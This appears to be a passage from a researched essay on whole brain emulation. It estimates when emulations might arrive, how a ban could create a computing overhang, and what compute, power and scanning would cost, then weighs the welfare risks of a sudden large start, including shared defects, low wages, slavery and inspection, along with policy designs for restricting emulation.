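Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never became good enough for emulation. These dates follow from Sandberg's guesses in 2014 and aren't a current forecast.

The model is more useful for estimating what will arrive last. Hardware came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But those shares depend heavily on the data. With an older set of computer prices, hardware came last in only 32%, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%, and the median date moved to 2059. When Sandberg assumed that computing per dollar would grow exponentially and never level off, the median moved to 2115, with hardware usually last. The date is later despite the unlimited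 growth because a single exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000.

### What a million dollars would run

Sandberg measured an overhang by its overshoot, the number of emulations that one million dollars can run when emulation arrives. He chose that amount because an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price.

If hardware arrives last, the overshoot can't exceed 1. The project can only just afford enough computing for one emulation, so a budget of a million dollars gives an overshoot of 1 and a budget of a billion gives 0.001. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers have kept improving in the meantime, and the overshoot can be any size.

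The overshoot stayed below 1,000 in the densest half of the scenarios. The rest were spread extremely widely. The paper puts the 25% mark at several billion and the 10% mark at 10^16, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all scenarios or only of those where hardware wasn't last. At an overshoot of 10^16, a million dollars would pay for more than a million emulations for every person alive. Overshoots that large occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough happens after decades of growth in computing. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these cases are. His curves for computing power were also very uncertain, with a 90% range for 2100 that spans 37 powers of ten.

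He tells readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. The neuroscience date is the weakest. He doubts that anyone can estimate it, because researchers won't know what kind of problem they face until they are well into solving it. He also assumed that the problem can be solved.

### A date for permission

Sandberg's model has no date for permission. Adding one is an extension of his work, not part of it:

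arrival = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date, permission date).

Suppose scanning is ready in 2045 and neuroscience in 2050, and a project with $100 million can first afford enough computing in 2060. Hardware comes last, so the overshoot is 0.01. Now suppose a ban lasts until 2080. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it grows about 1,000-fold in those twenty years, and the overshoot rises to about 10. The ban alone has created an overhang, because the project that could have started one emulation in 2060 can start 1,000 in 2080.

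A ban that ended in 2055 would have no effect, and neither would one that ended in 2080 if the neuroscience took until 2090. In nearly all of Sandberg's scenarios, computing has levelled off by 2100, so a ban late in the century would add less to the overhang than an equally long ban earlier.

The extension also gives a rough idea of how often a ban would delay emulation. On Sandberg's dates, a ban until 2064 would delay it in half of the scenarios where it ever arrives. Metzinger's moratorium until 2050 would do so in fewer than a quarter, since three-quarters of the arrival dates fall after 2053. These estimates assume that a ban doesn't slow the research itself, but the broader bans would.

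### Is hardware still the last thing missing?

In more than half of Sandberg's scenarios, a lack of hardware held back emulation, but that looks out of date. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation would need 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $600 million at roughly $30,000 each. A billion-dollar project could already afford that, so the hardware may already be available by Sandberg's definition.

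Zanichelli and colleagues are less optimistic. They compare the machine needed for a moderately detailed human emulation with xAI's Colossus. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), puts the first Colossus data centre at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, fifteen times the memo's figure. Much of the difference comes from the memo's more efficient software. At $30,000 a chip, a machine of that size would cost $9 billion. If prices halved every two years, the cost would fall to $1 billion in the early 2030s.

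Scanning and neuron models will probably take longer than that, so some overhang is likely to build up whether or not anyone restricts emulation.

The overhang would not necessarily be enormous. Schons's guess for the first human emulation is close to 2048. If computing per dollar doubles every two years from 2026, the overshoot in 2048 would be about 3 with 20,000 chips per emulation, or about 0.2 with 300,000. A twenty-year ban starting then would raise those figures to about 3,500 and 230. These are large increases, but the results are still far below the billions in Sandberg's tail, which would require a much simpler brain or much faster progress in chips.

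### Counting the copies

Overshoot says what a million dollars buys, but a buyer can't run more copies than the world has chips for. The number that could start at once is

copies = total computing × share used ÷ need per emulation.

The memo uses a figure of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, taken from a forecast of chip production. If 1% of them, or one million, ran emulations, that would be enough for 50 copies.

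Nobody will have a human emulation by then, but suppose somebody did, and a ban delayed its use for ten years. If capacity doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold, and the same 1% would run 1,600 copies in 2037. If capacity doubled every year, it would grow 1,024-fold, and the 1% would run about 51,000 copies.

An error in the need per emulation changes all of these numbers in proportion.

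| H100-equivalents per emulation | Copies at the end of 2027 | After ten years, doubling every two years | After ten years, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 16,000 | 512,000 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1,600 | 51,000 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 160 | 5,100 |

A tenfold error in either direction is quite possible. The comparison with Colossus would put the computing requirement higher than the bottom row's figure. Reaching the top row's figure would take drastic simplification, since simulating the neurons alone needs about 2,300 chips in the memo's model. A tenfold error has the same effect as 6.6 years of delay if capacity doubles every two years, or 3.3 years if it doubles every year. The difference between a five-year ban and a ten-year ban therefore matters less than the uncertainty in how much computing an emulation needs.

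The 1% figure is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. If OpenAI had stopped all its other work, it could have run 87 emulations at 20,000 H100-equivalents each. Anthropic could have run about 60. One large company that switched to emulations could therefore use much more than 1% of the world's computing. If AI could do the same work for less, emulations might use almost none.

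The number of copies also depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If only the United States banned runs, most of the capacity in the formula would stay off limits. But 1% of the Chinese share could still run about five copies at the end of 2027, assuming the shares stayed the same.

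### How fast computing is growing

The memo's total for 2027 holds up well. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installing chips takes time, so about 16 million were running if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the 20 million sold would become 135 million by the end of 2027, and the 16 million running would become 108 million. The figure for running chips is the relevant one for emulations, and it gives 54 copies, compared with 50 from the memo's total.

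The growth rates in the ten-year example are harder to judge. Both are slower than recent growth. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for a decade, 1% of it would run about 480,000 copies.

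Doubling AI computing capacity every year for ten years would be very hard to pay for. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and says that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, companies would have to raise their spending by about 54% a year to double capacity annually. After ten years they would be spending about $74 trillion a year, around two-thirds of current world output. Doubling capacity every two years would require raising spending by only about 9% a year, to $2.3 trillion after ten years.

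So 1,600 copies is a reasonable guess for the end of a ten-year ban that began in 2027. Reaching 51,000 would probably require AI to transform the economy first, which could happen. If AI made economies grow several times faster, there might be money for more chips, but there would also be a lot of other demand for them.

A ban that began later would start from a higher base. If capacity doubled every two years from 2027 to 2047, 1% of it would run about 51,000 copies in 2047 without any ban. By the end of a ten-year ban starting then, the same share would run 1.6 million. The number grows 32-fold during the ban whether it starts early or late, but by the 2040s most people would already find the starting number alarming.

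### Memory and connections

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a chip with 2.3 times the H100's rate counts as 2.3 H100s. But the memo's emulation needs 20,000 chips mainly for their memory, so a new chip that counts as two H100s but has no more memory than one would still replace only one.

Sandberg's model has the same weakness. He counted only processing, because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processors were fast enough. He was right about ordinary disks, but the assumption is doubtful for fast memory. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

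It is unclear how much this lowers the count. Zanichelli and colleagues show that over the past two decades processing speed has grown much faster than the rate at which chips can read memory or exchange data. Memory capacity has kept up better in recent AI chips. Google's TPUv7, which counts as 2.3 H100s in the example above, holds 192 gigabytes, 2.4 times as much as an H100. Epoch AI also finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while raw operations grew 2.6-fold. Brain emulation is a different task, but it too spends much of its time moving data. So, at least for now, counting in H100-equivalents doesn't seem to overstate growth in the capacity to run emulations.

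Connections between chips affect how fast each copy runs more than how many copies can run at once. Schons explains that the Fudan simulation ran slowly mainly because its chips had to wait for signals from one another. Separate emulations don't need to exchange signals, so running a second doesn't slow the first if each has its own machine.

The chips running an emulation have to be close together. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each can't together run one emulation, although their chips count towards the world total. Much of the world's capacity is in small or scattered sites, so the formula gives an upper limit on how many copies could run at once.

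Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, enough for 38 emulations. Another Meta site, Hyperion, is due to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough for 185. Before long, one owner could start more emulations in a single building than the whole world would run at 1% in 2027.

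Starting copies elsewhere would take a little longer. An emulation's state fills about two petabytes, which would take nearly two days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. That would hardly delay a company, but it would allow nearly two days to detect someone smuggling a copy out.

### Thirty megawatts each

Electricity may limit the number of copies more firmly than money. Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. That is about 1.5 kilowatts for each of 20 million H100-equivalents. An emulation running on 20,000 H100-equivalents would use 30 megawatts, roughly 1.5 million times as much as a living brain.

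Fifty copies would need 1.5 gigawatts, which is possible today, since OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ten-year examples assume that emulations use only 1% of the chips, so the other 99% would need power too. At current efficiency, 3.2 billion H100-equivalents in all would use 4,800 gigawatts, and 102 billion would use about 154,000. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

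Chips will use less power per calculation by then. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold according to its figures, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing grew about 17-fold. Computing per watt therefore grew almost 1.8-fold. If that rate continued for ten years, efficiency would improve about 18-fold. The slower example would then need about 270 gigawatts, or 8% of the electricity the world generates now. The faster one would need about 8,500 gigawatts, more than twice current world generation. On power, as on spending, 1,600 copies look feasible and 51,000 look hard to reach.

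Sandberg also found that an emulation would use much more power than a brain in most of his scenarios, and more than the world's electricity supply in some. But he treated energy separately and didn't let its cost delay his dates. Including that cost would push back the hardware date in many scenarios, particularly the early ones. It would matter least in the scenarios where neuroscience arrives late, which have the largest overshoots, because an emulation might need very little power by then.

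### Two prices for a human scan

Whether the copies come from one person or from thousands depends largely on what a scan costs, and estimates of that differ enormously.

Schons estimates that the first human scan would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. He bases this on a mouse scan, which he thinks would cost a few hundred million dollars the first time and tens of millions after that, and multiplies by a thousand. The first scan costs more because it includes the cost of the microscopes, while later ones need only tissue processing, storage and computing.

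Even a cost of $100 billion would require much progress. That is a little over a dollar per neuron, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) forecasts that the cost per neuron will fall to about a dollar by 2030. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, according to Schons, and at that price a human wiring diagram would cost $8.6 trillion. He assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading.

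The memo estimates that a one-year scan would cost only about $4 billion. This is lower than Schons's estimate mostly because the memo relies on 16,000 fast microscopes, which cost up to $250,000 each and can't yet resolve enough detail. Today's best expansion microscopy is 56 times slower, so a one-year scan would take about 900,000 microscopes. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $225 billion, more than Schons's estimate.

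The two estimates also cover different costs. Schons's estimate includes processing the tissue and storing and analysing the data at current prices. The memo's $4 billion is mainly for microscopes, and the chemicals, storage and a staff of one or two thousand would cost extra. So $4 billion is best read as the price if the new microscope works and everything else stays fairly cheap.

### Many copies of few people

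Suppose someone with a working emulation has another $20 billion to spend. Schons estimates that this might pay for scanning one more person. The same money would buy enough chips to run 33 more copies of the person already scanned, since each copy needs 20,000 chips costing $600 million in total. An employer who mainly wants more workers will buy the chips rather than pay for another scan.

On the memo's figures, the choice between scanning a new person and copying the same one again is much closer, at least at first. The microscopes should last three to five years, so at one brain a year, each scan would use up about $1 billion worth of them, which is not much more than the chips for one copy would cost. A company that wanted variety could get a new person for less than three times the price of another copy.

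A long ban would make copying an emulation cheaper relative to scanning another brain. If chip prices halved every two years, the hardware for one emulation would cost about $19 million after ten years. Scans may get cheaper too, but they depend on slow chemistry, so their price will probably fall more slowly. If it didn't fall at all, one more scan would then cost as much as the hardware for about 50 copies on the memo's figures, and about 1,000 on Schons's.

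Scanning also takes time. If one facility scans one brain a year throughout a ten-year ban, it will have ten templates at the end. Running 1,600 copies would then mean 160 of each person, and running 51,000 would mean more than 5,000 of each. If the first human emulation is generic, as Schons expects, every copy could start from the same template.

Sandberg expected few templates only in the scenarios where scanning arrives last, which make up 8% or 17% of the total. But he counted scanning as ready once somebody could scan a single brain, however much that cost. If each scan costs billions, there could be few templates even decades after scanning becomes possible.

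A large stock of scans is also expensive to keep. The memo estimates that the images of one human brain would fill about ten exabytes after compression and cost $2.4 billion a year to keep in rented storage. Owning the disks would be cheaper, perhaps $100–500 million. The data that software extracts from the images, such as the wiring, would take up only a few petabytes and cost less than $1 million a year to store. During a long ban, the owners would be tempted to keep the extracted data and delete the images. They might regret this if the neuron models turned out to need a detail that nobody had extracted.

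Few companies would pay for scans that they couldn't run for twenty years. People who hoped to live again might have their brains preserved instead, which needs no microscopes, and leave the scanning until later. Thousands of preserved brains could accumulate this way. When the ban ended, scanning each one would still take thousands of microscopes months or a year, while copies of the handful of people already scanned could immediately run on every chip the scans' owners could afford.

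## Whether a sudden start would leave emulations worse off

A sudden start would be worse for emulations only if the larger number made each one more likely to suffer, or let a mistake affect more of them before anyone corrected it. Starting alongside 1,599 others doesn't by itself make an emulation feel more pain. But an unnoticed defect would be in every copy. Cheap copying could drive down what emulations earn until they had to accept almost any conditions. Laws and inspectors that could protect fifty emulations might fail to protect thousands.

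### One defect in every copy

Suppose a fault in the neuron models leaves an emulation in pain, and its owner copies it before anybody finds out. Then

expected harm = p × N × t × b,

where p is the chance of a serious defect, N is the number of copies, t is how long they run before somebody notices and stops them, and b is how bad each day is for one copy. If b stays the same, one can simply count days of suffering. A 50% chance of a defect, 50 copies and 30 days unnoticed give an expected 750 days of suffering.

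A ten-year ban could make the first cohort 32 times as large, or 1,024 times if computing capacity doubled every year. Waiting would do no worse only if p × t fell by at least the same factor.

| Start | Copies | p × t that gives 750 days | Time to notice if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 15 days | 150 days |
| After a ban, 32-fold growth | 1,600 | 11 hours | 4.7 days |
| After a ban, 1,024-fold growth | 51,000 | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |

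These are days as the emulation experiences them, so the emulation's speed matters too. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, points out that a digital mind could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours. If the chips on sale after a ban ran each emulation ten times as fast, staff would have to notice the defect in a tenth of the time to keep the number of those days the same.

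Faster detection could account for most of the fall. Software that monitored every emulation's activity and raised an alarm within a day instead of a month would by itself cut t 30-fold, and an alarm within an hour would cut it 720-fold. But the software would have to recognise suffering in an emulation, and nobody has a test for that. Better neuron models would also lower p, if the ban allowed people to develop them.

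There is hardly any evidence about how far either would fall in ten years, because nobody has had an emulation to examine. The closest evidence is from work on predicting the activity of worm neurons, where about 30 times as many recordings might keep predictions accurate for six times as long. Errors in predicting activity aren't the same as the chance of causing pain, but that rate of progress makes a 32-fold fall from better models alone look optimistic. A 1,024-fold fall would probably need almost immediate detection.

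It makes some difference whether the copies come from one template. If each of 1,600 different people had an independent 10% chance of a defect, about 160 of them would suffer. With 1,600 copies of one person, either all of them suffer or none do. The expected number is the same, but a shared defect is easier to fix, since researchers can find it by examining one copy thoroughly and then repair the rest the same way. Scanning more people wouldn't protect against a fault in the neuron models, because every emulation would use the same models.

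The break-even also assumes that people will find the defect by running emulations. They wouldn't if the emulations behaved normally while in constant pain and nobody had the science to discover this until 2040, whether or not any emulations were running. If emulation began in 2027 and grew from 50 copies to 1,600 over ten years, the copies would suffer about 4,500 years of pain in total before a ban lasting until 2037 would have ended. With a defect like that, waiting is clearly better, however large the cohort that starts after the ban.

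### Starting with one copy

N is the number of copies people actually run, which can be smaller than the number they could run. With the same 50% chance of a defect and 30 days to notice it, starting 1,600 copies together gives an expected 24,000 days of suffering, while starting one gives 15 days, even if the other chips could run thousands more.

Suppose the laboratory watches that copy for a month, which gives it a 90% chance of finding a serious defect if there is one. The chance that a defect exists and has escaped notice is then 5%. If the laboratory now starts all 1,600 copies and again takes a month to notice anything wrong, the expected total is about 2,400 days, a tenth of the original figure but still more than three times the 750 for an early start with fifty copies. Running 40 copies for a month before starting all 1,600, and finding nine-tenths of the remaining defects, would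 reduce the total to 315 days.

An early start could use the same method. Testing one copy before starting fifty would result in 90 days of suffering, so starting early would still be better than starting late. But the difference would shrink from more than 23,000 days to 225. In this example, most of the extra harm comes from starting many copies together rather than from starting late.

The assumption that every stage catches nine-tenths of the remaining defects is optimistic. Pain that doesn't affect speech or movement might go unnoticed in one copy and then in forty. The first copy might also spend its month in a quiet virtual room, while later copies work sixteen hours a day in an office. Some kinds of distress would appear only under the working conditions employers intended.

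The owners would also have to leave almost all their chips idle for two months, which would be expensive for a company whose rival had started 1,600 workers on the first day.

### How low the wage can go

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) works out what competition would do to emulations. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions and perhaps with a loan to repay for its own computer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living.

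The copy reasons the same way, so copying continues until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the least she would accept. If another emulated lawyer will accept less, that lawyer keeps making copies after she stops. Eventually, a large share of contract lawyers are copies of whoever will work for the least. The others lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than before.

Hanson thinks emulations' preferences wouldn't hold wages above subsistence for long, even though few people who would make productive emulations would choose to live at that level. Copying favours people who will accept low wages, and it passes on their values much more reliably than parents pass theirs on to children. Investors could speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the best borrowers. They might torture an emulation, restarting it from the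 same saved state each time to see what worked. Hanson doesn't advocate this, and suspects that people's values are varied enough to make it unnecessary.

Hanson also gives a large part of the overhang argument in the same essay, although he is concerned with politicians delaying the technology for fear of competition, not with a ban to protect the emulations. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so copying would be cheaper when it began. The first few dozen people to become emulations could then fill almost every kind of job with billions of copies, leaving little room for anyone who came later. Delay would therefore make the change more unequal and more sudden. Hanson would rather accept emulations, or at worst tax them and compensate the people who lose by their arrival, though he notes that such a tax would take from poor copies to benefit relatively rich humans.

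His essay also gives a reason to expect a slower start. Even a good lawyer has to learn a new job, mostly by watching colleagues, and at first most of those colleagues would be humans working at human speed. A company with 1,600 copies ready on the first day might not have useful work for all of them for months. The whole argument also assumes that AI can't do the same work far more cheaply.

Where emulations compete for work, their wages will fall as computing gets cheaper, with or without a ban. At 2026 prices, no emulation could work for less than about $40,000 an hour without a subsidy, so an early start would give legislatures time to limit hours or copying before wages got very low. After a long ban, wages could fall about as fast as the copies learned their jobs.

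### A life worth living at the lowest wage

Low wages needn't make emulations miserable. Hanson expects most of them to "value life even when life is hard", since those who don't would refuse to make copies. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, adds that an emulation at subsistence level can only just pay for its computing, but it never goes hungry or falls ill, and a virtual penthouse costs little more than a virtual hut. Employers would copy a few exceptionally able people who like hard work. Emulations that couldn't earn enough could run more slowly instead of giving up their freedom.

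In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of the book, Scott Alexander describes one way to get work out of such people. An employer gives one emulation a holiday every day, and each morning makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and works cheerfully, while 99.9% of the emulations running at any moment are at work. But only one emulation had the holiday, so someone who adds up experiences as they happen should count one holiday and a thousand days of work.

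Choosing to exist is also a weak test of whether a life is good. The lawyer decides for the copy before the copy knows what its life will be like. If the copy changes its mind, it may have no savings and no way to pay for its computer except by working. Someone who clung to life out of fear would also pass Hanson's selection, because their minimum would be as low as that of someone who enjoyed every day.

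Bryan Caplan, an economist and one of Hanson's colleagues, thinks the copies might not have a choice. Writing for Econlib (2016), he argues that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. The people who made the first ones would choose which brains to copy and where the copies woke up. They could pick someone docile, make a few dozen copies, and give them life-or-death reasons to do their best. The owners would then know how much the person could do, and could demand as much from every later copy. Caplan told Hanson that if owners treated docile copies as slaves, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*.

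Before Caplan set out these steps, Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and explained in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, why he doubted that all emulations would be slaves. Owners have profited from total control and the threat of pain in simple work such as rowing a galley, mining or picking cotton. Complex work depends on motivation and judgement, so owners usually gave skilled slaves more freedom and some income of their own. He found that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority. Hanson expects most emulated jobs to be complex, and the first emulations to be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. A reader added that if emulations earn barely more than they cost to run, the cost of guarding a slave could wipe out the profit.

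But Hanson admits that if the law allowed slavery, one enslaved emulation would be enough, because its copies could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. His historical comparison is also less reassuring for workers whom an owner can reset. Unlike a plantation owner, an emulation's owner could try twenty punishments on the same worker and keep only the version that worked hardest. The reader who doubted that slavery would be profitable also noticed that an owner could raise one emulation in constant fear of punishment and then copy it, spreading the cost over all the copies.

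Alexander worries instead that an emulation's owner might control the part of its brain that produces reward, and so make it want nothing except the task it was doing. The emulation might then sincerely report that it was happy, and any inspection that relied on asking it would fail.

All these arguments are speculative, but the disagreement between Caplan and Hanson depends largely on whether laws against slavery exist when copying begins. An early start isn't clearly better, because 1,600 emulations started after twenty years of legal preparation might all be free, whereas even fifty could all be slaves if they started before any such laws existed.

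### Hidden copies and overworked inspectors

Laws would not protect copies that nobody knew about. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole a single copy of an emulation could make millions of illicit copies and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. Torture would leave no marks on them. He expected emulations to take elaborate precautions, such as living in robot bodies whose skulls destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, or refusing to travel as data without strong encryption.

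On 2026 hardware, someone who stole an emulation would need about 20,000 chips and 30 megawatts to run it, which would be hard to hide. If chips improved at recent rates for another twenty years, the same run might need about 90 kilowatts and $600,000 worth of chips, which could fit in an ordinary commercial building. So an overhang would make secret slavery much easier from the first day. But an early start would give thieves more time to steal the files, and a thief who took one while computing was expensive could keep it until computing was cheap. Unless people can protect the files, starting early only postpones this danger.

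Employers would also have reason to hide copies that were willing to work. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), a written exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson imagines that an emulation costs $1 a year to run but that the law sets its wage at $100. An emulated businessman who wants 10,000 employees would have to pay $1 million a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, in every country. Hanson doubts that any law could keep wages above ten times their unregulated level.

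Hughes replied that people also break speed limits and minimum wage laws, and that governments respond by enforcing them better. He said he sped every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because there were too few police officers to catch him. Cameras or trackers could catch everyone cheaply, and the public could then decide whether it wanted the limit. Emulation rules may be enforceable in a similar way. Data centres already measure how their chips use power and memory, so software might be able to flag a program that looked like a brain. But the public would have to accept this monitoring, which would need to cover small private sites as well as large companies.

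If people inspect the emulations, the number of emulations matters more than the simple formula suggests. Five inspectors who each examine one emulation a day can check fifty emulations every ten days. With 1,600 emulations, a full round would take 320 days. The number of emulations (N) and the time each waits (t) have both risen 32-fold, so the expected harm from mistreatment rises about 1,000-fold. Examining a sample is enough to find a defect that all copies share, but it can miss cruelty, because one owner may treat copies well while another tortures them. A government could keep the wait at ten days by hiring 160 inspectors, but it would have to train them before the ban ended.

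An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, lists temporary bans among the possible causes of a sudden jump in the number of digital minds. A jump could leave people with more minds than they were morally or legally ready to respect, and could make those minds look like a threat. But the essay also describes possible advantages. The end of a ban gives everyone a deadline for agreeing on new rules, which gradual growth doesn't. A sudden arrival might also shock people into seeing digital minds as more than tools, whereas a slow one would let people get used to mistreating them.

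An early start might not stay manageable either. According to the essay, even growth of 10% a year could soon outrun people's willingness to extend moral concern. If the number of emulations doubled every two years, it would grow by about 41% a year, so legislators would have only a few years to act while numbers were small. Caviola and Saad's participants expected only moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first digital mind, and limited support for full civil rights. If that support takes ten years of living alongside emulations to develop, there would be 1,600 emulations by then after an early start, and about 51,000 after a ten-year ban.

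### When more copies are a gain

If most copies enjoy their lives, a large start may do more good than a small one. Hanson told Hughes that creating a life worth living is good, and that he is glad others created him. He therefore counts it against high legal wages that they would prevent most emulations from existing.

Suppose employers have $1,000 a year to spend on wages. They can employ 1,000 copies at $1 each or ten at $100 each. Suppose also that a year at the lower wage gives an emulation one unit of welfare and a year at the higher wage gives it fifty. The thousand poor copies then have 1,000 units in total and the ten rich ones have 500, so the low wage is better on a view that adds up everyone's welfare. Philosophers call the general result the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living will have a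 higher total. Hanson says he has never found this conclusion repugnant.

Hughes thinks that people who don't exist yet have no rights, and that limits on copying would make perfect sense. He would also cap emulations' working hours and give them at least 30% of their processing time for themselves. He accepts that this would reduce the number of emulations, just as compulsory schooling reduced the economic incentive to have children.

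On the total view, a ten-year ban also loses time that emulations could have enjoyed. If their number would have grown from 50 to 1,600, as assumed above, the loss is about 4,500 years of life across all copies. This matches the figure for undetected pain, but here it counts against waiting. After the ban, there can be as many emulations as there would have been without it, so nothing more is lost unless the ban has changed how people treat them.

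Such a change could easily matter more than the lost years. If ten years of preparation improved every later life by a tenth of the value of a good life, that would make up for the loss in about seven years, assuming the population kept doubling every two years. *Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* makes a similar argument for delay, since conditions for digital minds are so poor now. But if people learn to treat emulations well only by living with a few of them, starting early both avoids the lost years and leads to better treatment. Someone who holds the total view should therefore care less about when the first emulation runs than about which start leads to better long-term treatment.

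It isn't safe to assume that most of these lives would be good. Caviola and Saad asked 52 participants whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive on balance ten years after the first one. The median answer was 5, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly positive, and a fifth of participants expected a negative balance. The survey concerned minds produced by machine learning, and the median forecast was that within five years those minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. By contrast, the 100 million H100-equivalents in the forecast for 2027 could run only 5,000 emulations. Emulations would also inherit human moods and needs, so their lives could go quite differently from those of the minds in the survey.

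For someone who, like Metzinger, puts preventing suffering first, good lives don't offset bad ones, so what matters is how many emulations suffer and how much. If half of an early cohort of 50 were in pain, 25 would suffer. A late cohort of 1,600 would have fewer sufferers only if less than about 1.6% were in pain. So this view doesn't automatically favour waiting, although it removes one of the main reasons to start early, the extra years of happy life.

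The 25 would also suffer partly for the sake of others. The total view allows this if the later emulations gain enough. A view that only minimises suffering can allow it too, if it spares a larger number later. But many people think it wrong to impose such a risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it, and the first emulations may not have agreed. Hanson suggested that many of them might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of being revived) if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. He advised such people to give explicit permission beforehand. A volunteer's emulation would at least remember agreeing, though it might regret it.

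People who put preventing suffering first may prefer that nobody ever runs a human emulation, but they should still worry about an overhang if a ban might collapse. In the example of the shared defect, an early start with fifty copies gave an expected 750 days of suffering, and a sudden start with 1,600 gave 24,000. A permanent ban would therefore lead to more expected suffering than the early start if the chance of it collapsing into such a sudden start were above one in 32, or about 3%. This assumes that the early start causes no more suffering once someone has found the defect. If some of its growing population later became slaves, the ban could be better even with a much higher chance of collapse.

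## Whether a restriction can avoid or release the backlog safely

A restriction does the most damage if scans, neuron models and computers accumulate during it and it then ends abruptly. To avoid this, a government could try to stop them from accumulating, or it could control how fast people use them after the restriction ends.

### What each design lets pile up

A ban only on running human emulations would let computers, scans and perhaps finished neuron models pile up, and would provide no safe way to release that backlog. At first the ban would be fairly easy to enforce. A human emulation on 2026 hardware needs about 20,000 chips in one place and 30 megawatts of power, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for large AI training runs, which would combine technical controls on chips, records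 that trace them and regulators with authority over them. Nobody is likely to build such a worldwide system to protect emulations, but governments that had built one for AI could use it for emulations too.

Enforcement would get harder as the backlog grew. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smuggling and legal sales could spread so many chips that governments could no longer rule out large untracked stocks. It also describes progress in training AI across small, scattered sites. Scattered chips are little use for running an emulation, but after another twenty years of chip improvements, one small site would be enough to run one.

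A wider ban could also limit scanning and neuron models, so that only computing power accumulated. *We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* argues for a similar approach on welfare grounds, in which neuroscience research is regulated to prevent the creation of artificially conscious beings. Scanning whole human brains would be the easiest part to police, since even the 2026 memo's fast method needs 16,000 microscopes for a year. Neuron models would be the hardest, because researchers can improve them with slices of mouse brain and ordinary computers, and anyone can copy the published equations. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal everywhere. He adds that when the United States tried to control exports of an algorithm, the controls didn't work and the courts found them unconstitutional.

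A government could instead license a few runs of human emulations, each with a volunteer's consent, constant monitoring and an end date. These would use hardly any of the world's chips, so spare computing would pile up almost as fast as under a ban. They would also help researchers finish the neuron models, which would add to the backlog released if the licensing system collapsed. But people would learn what distresses an emulation while very few were running. The regulator would need staff who could judge how a laboratory treated its emulations, which is much harder than counting chips.

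Once emulation worked reliably, the restriction could limit the number of emulations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares two caps for AI, one on how much hardware a developer may own and one on how many operations a developer may perform in total. Chips that report their location to a central registry could make the hardware cap enforceable. But developers could respond by running their hardware for longer or getting more out of each operation.

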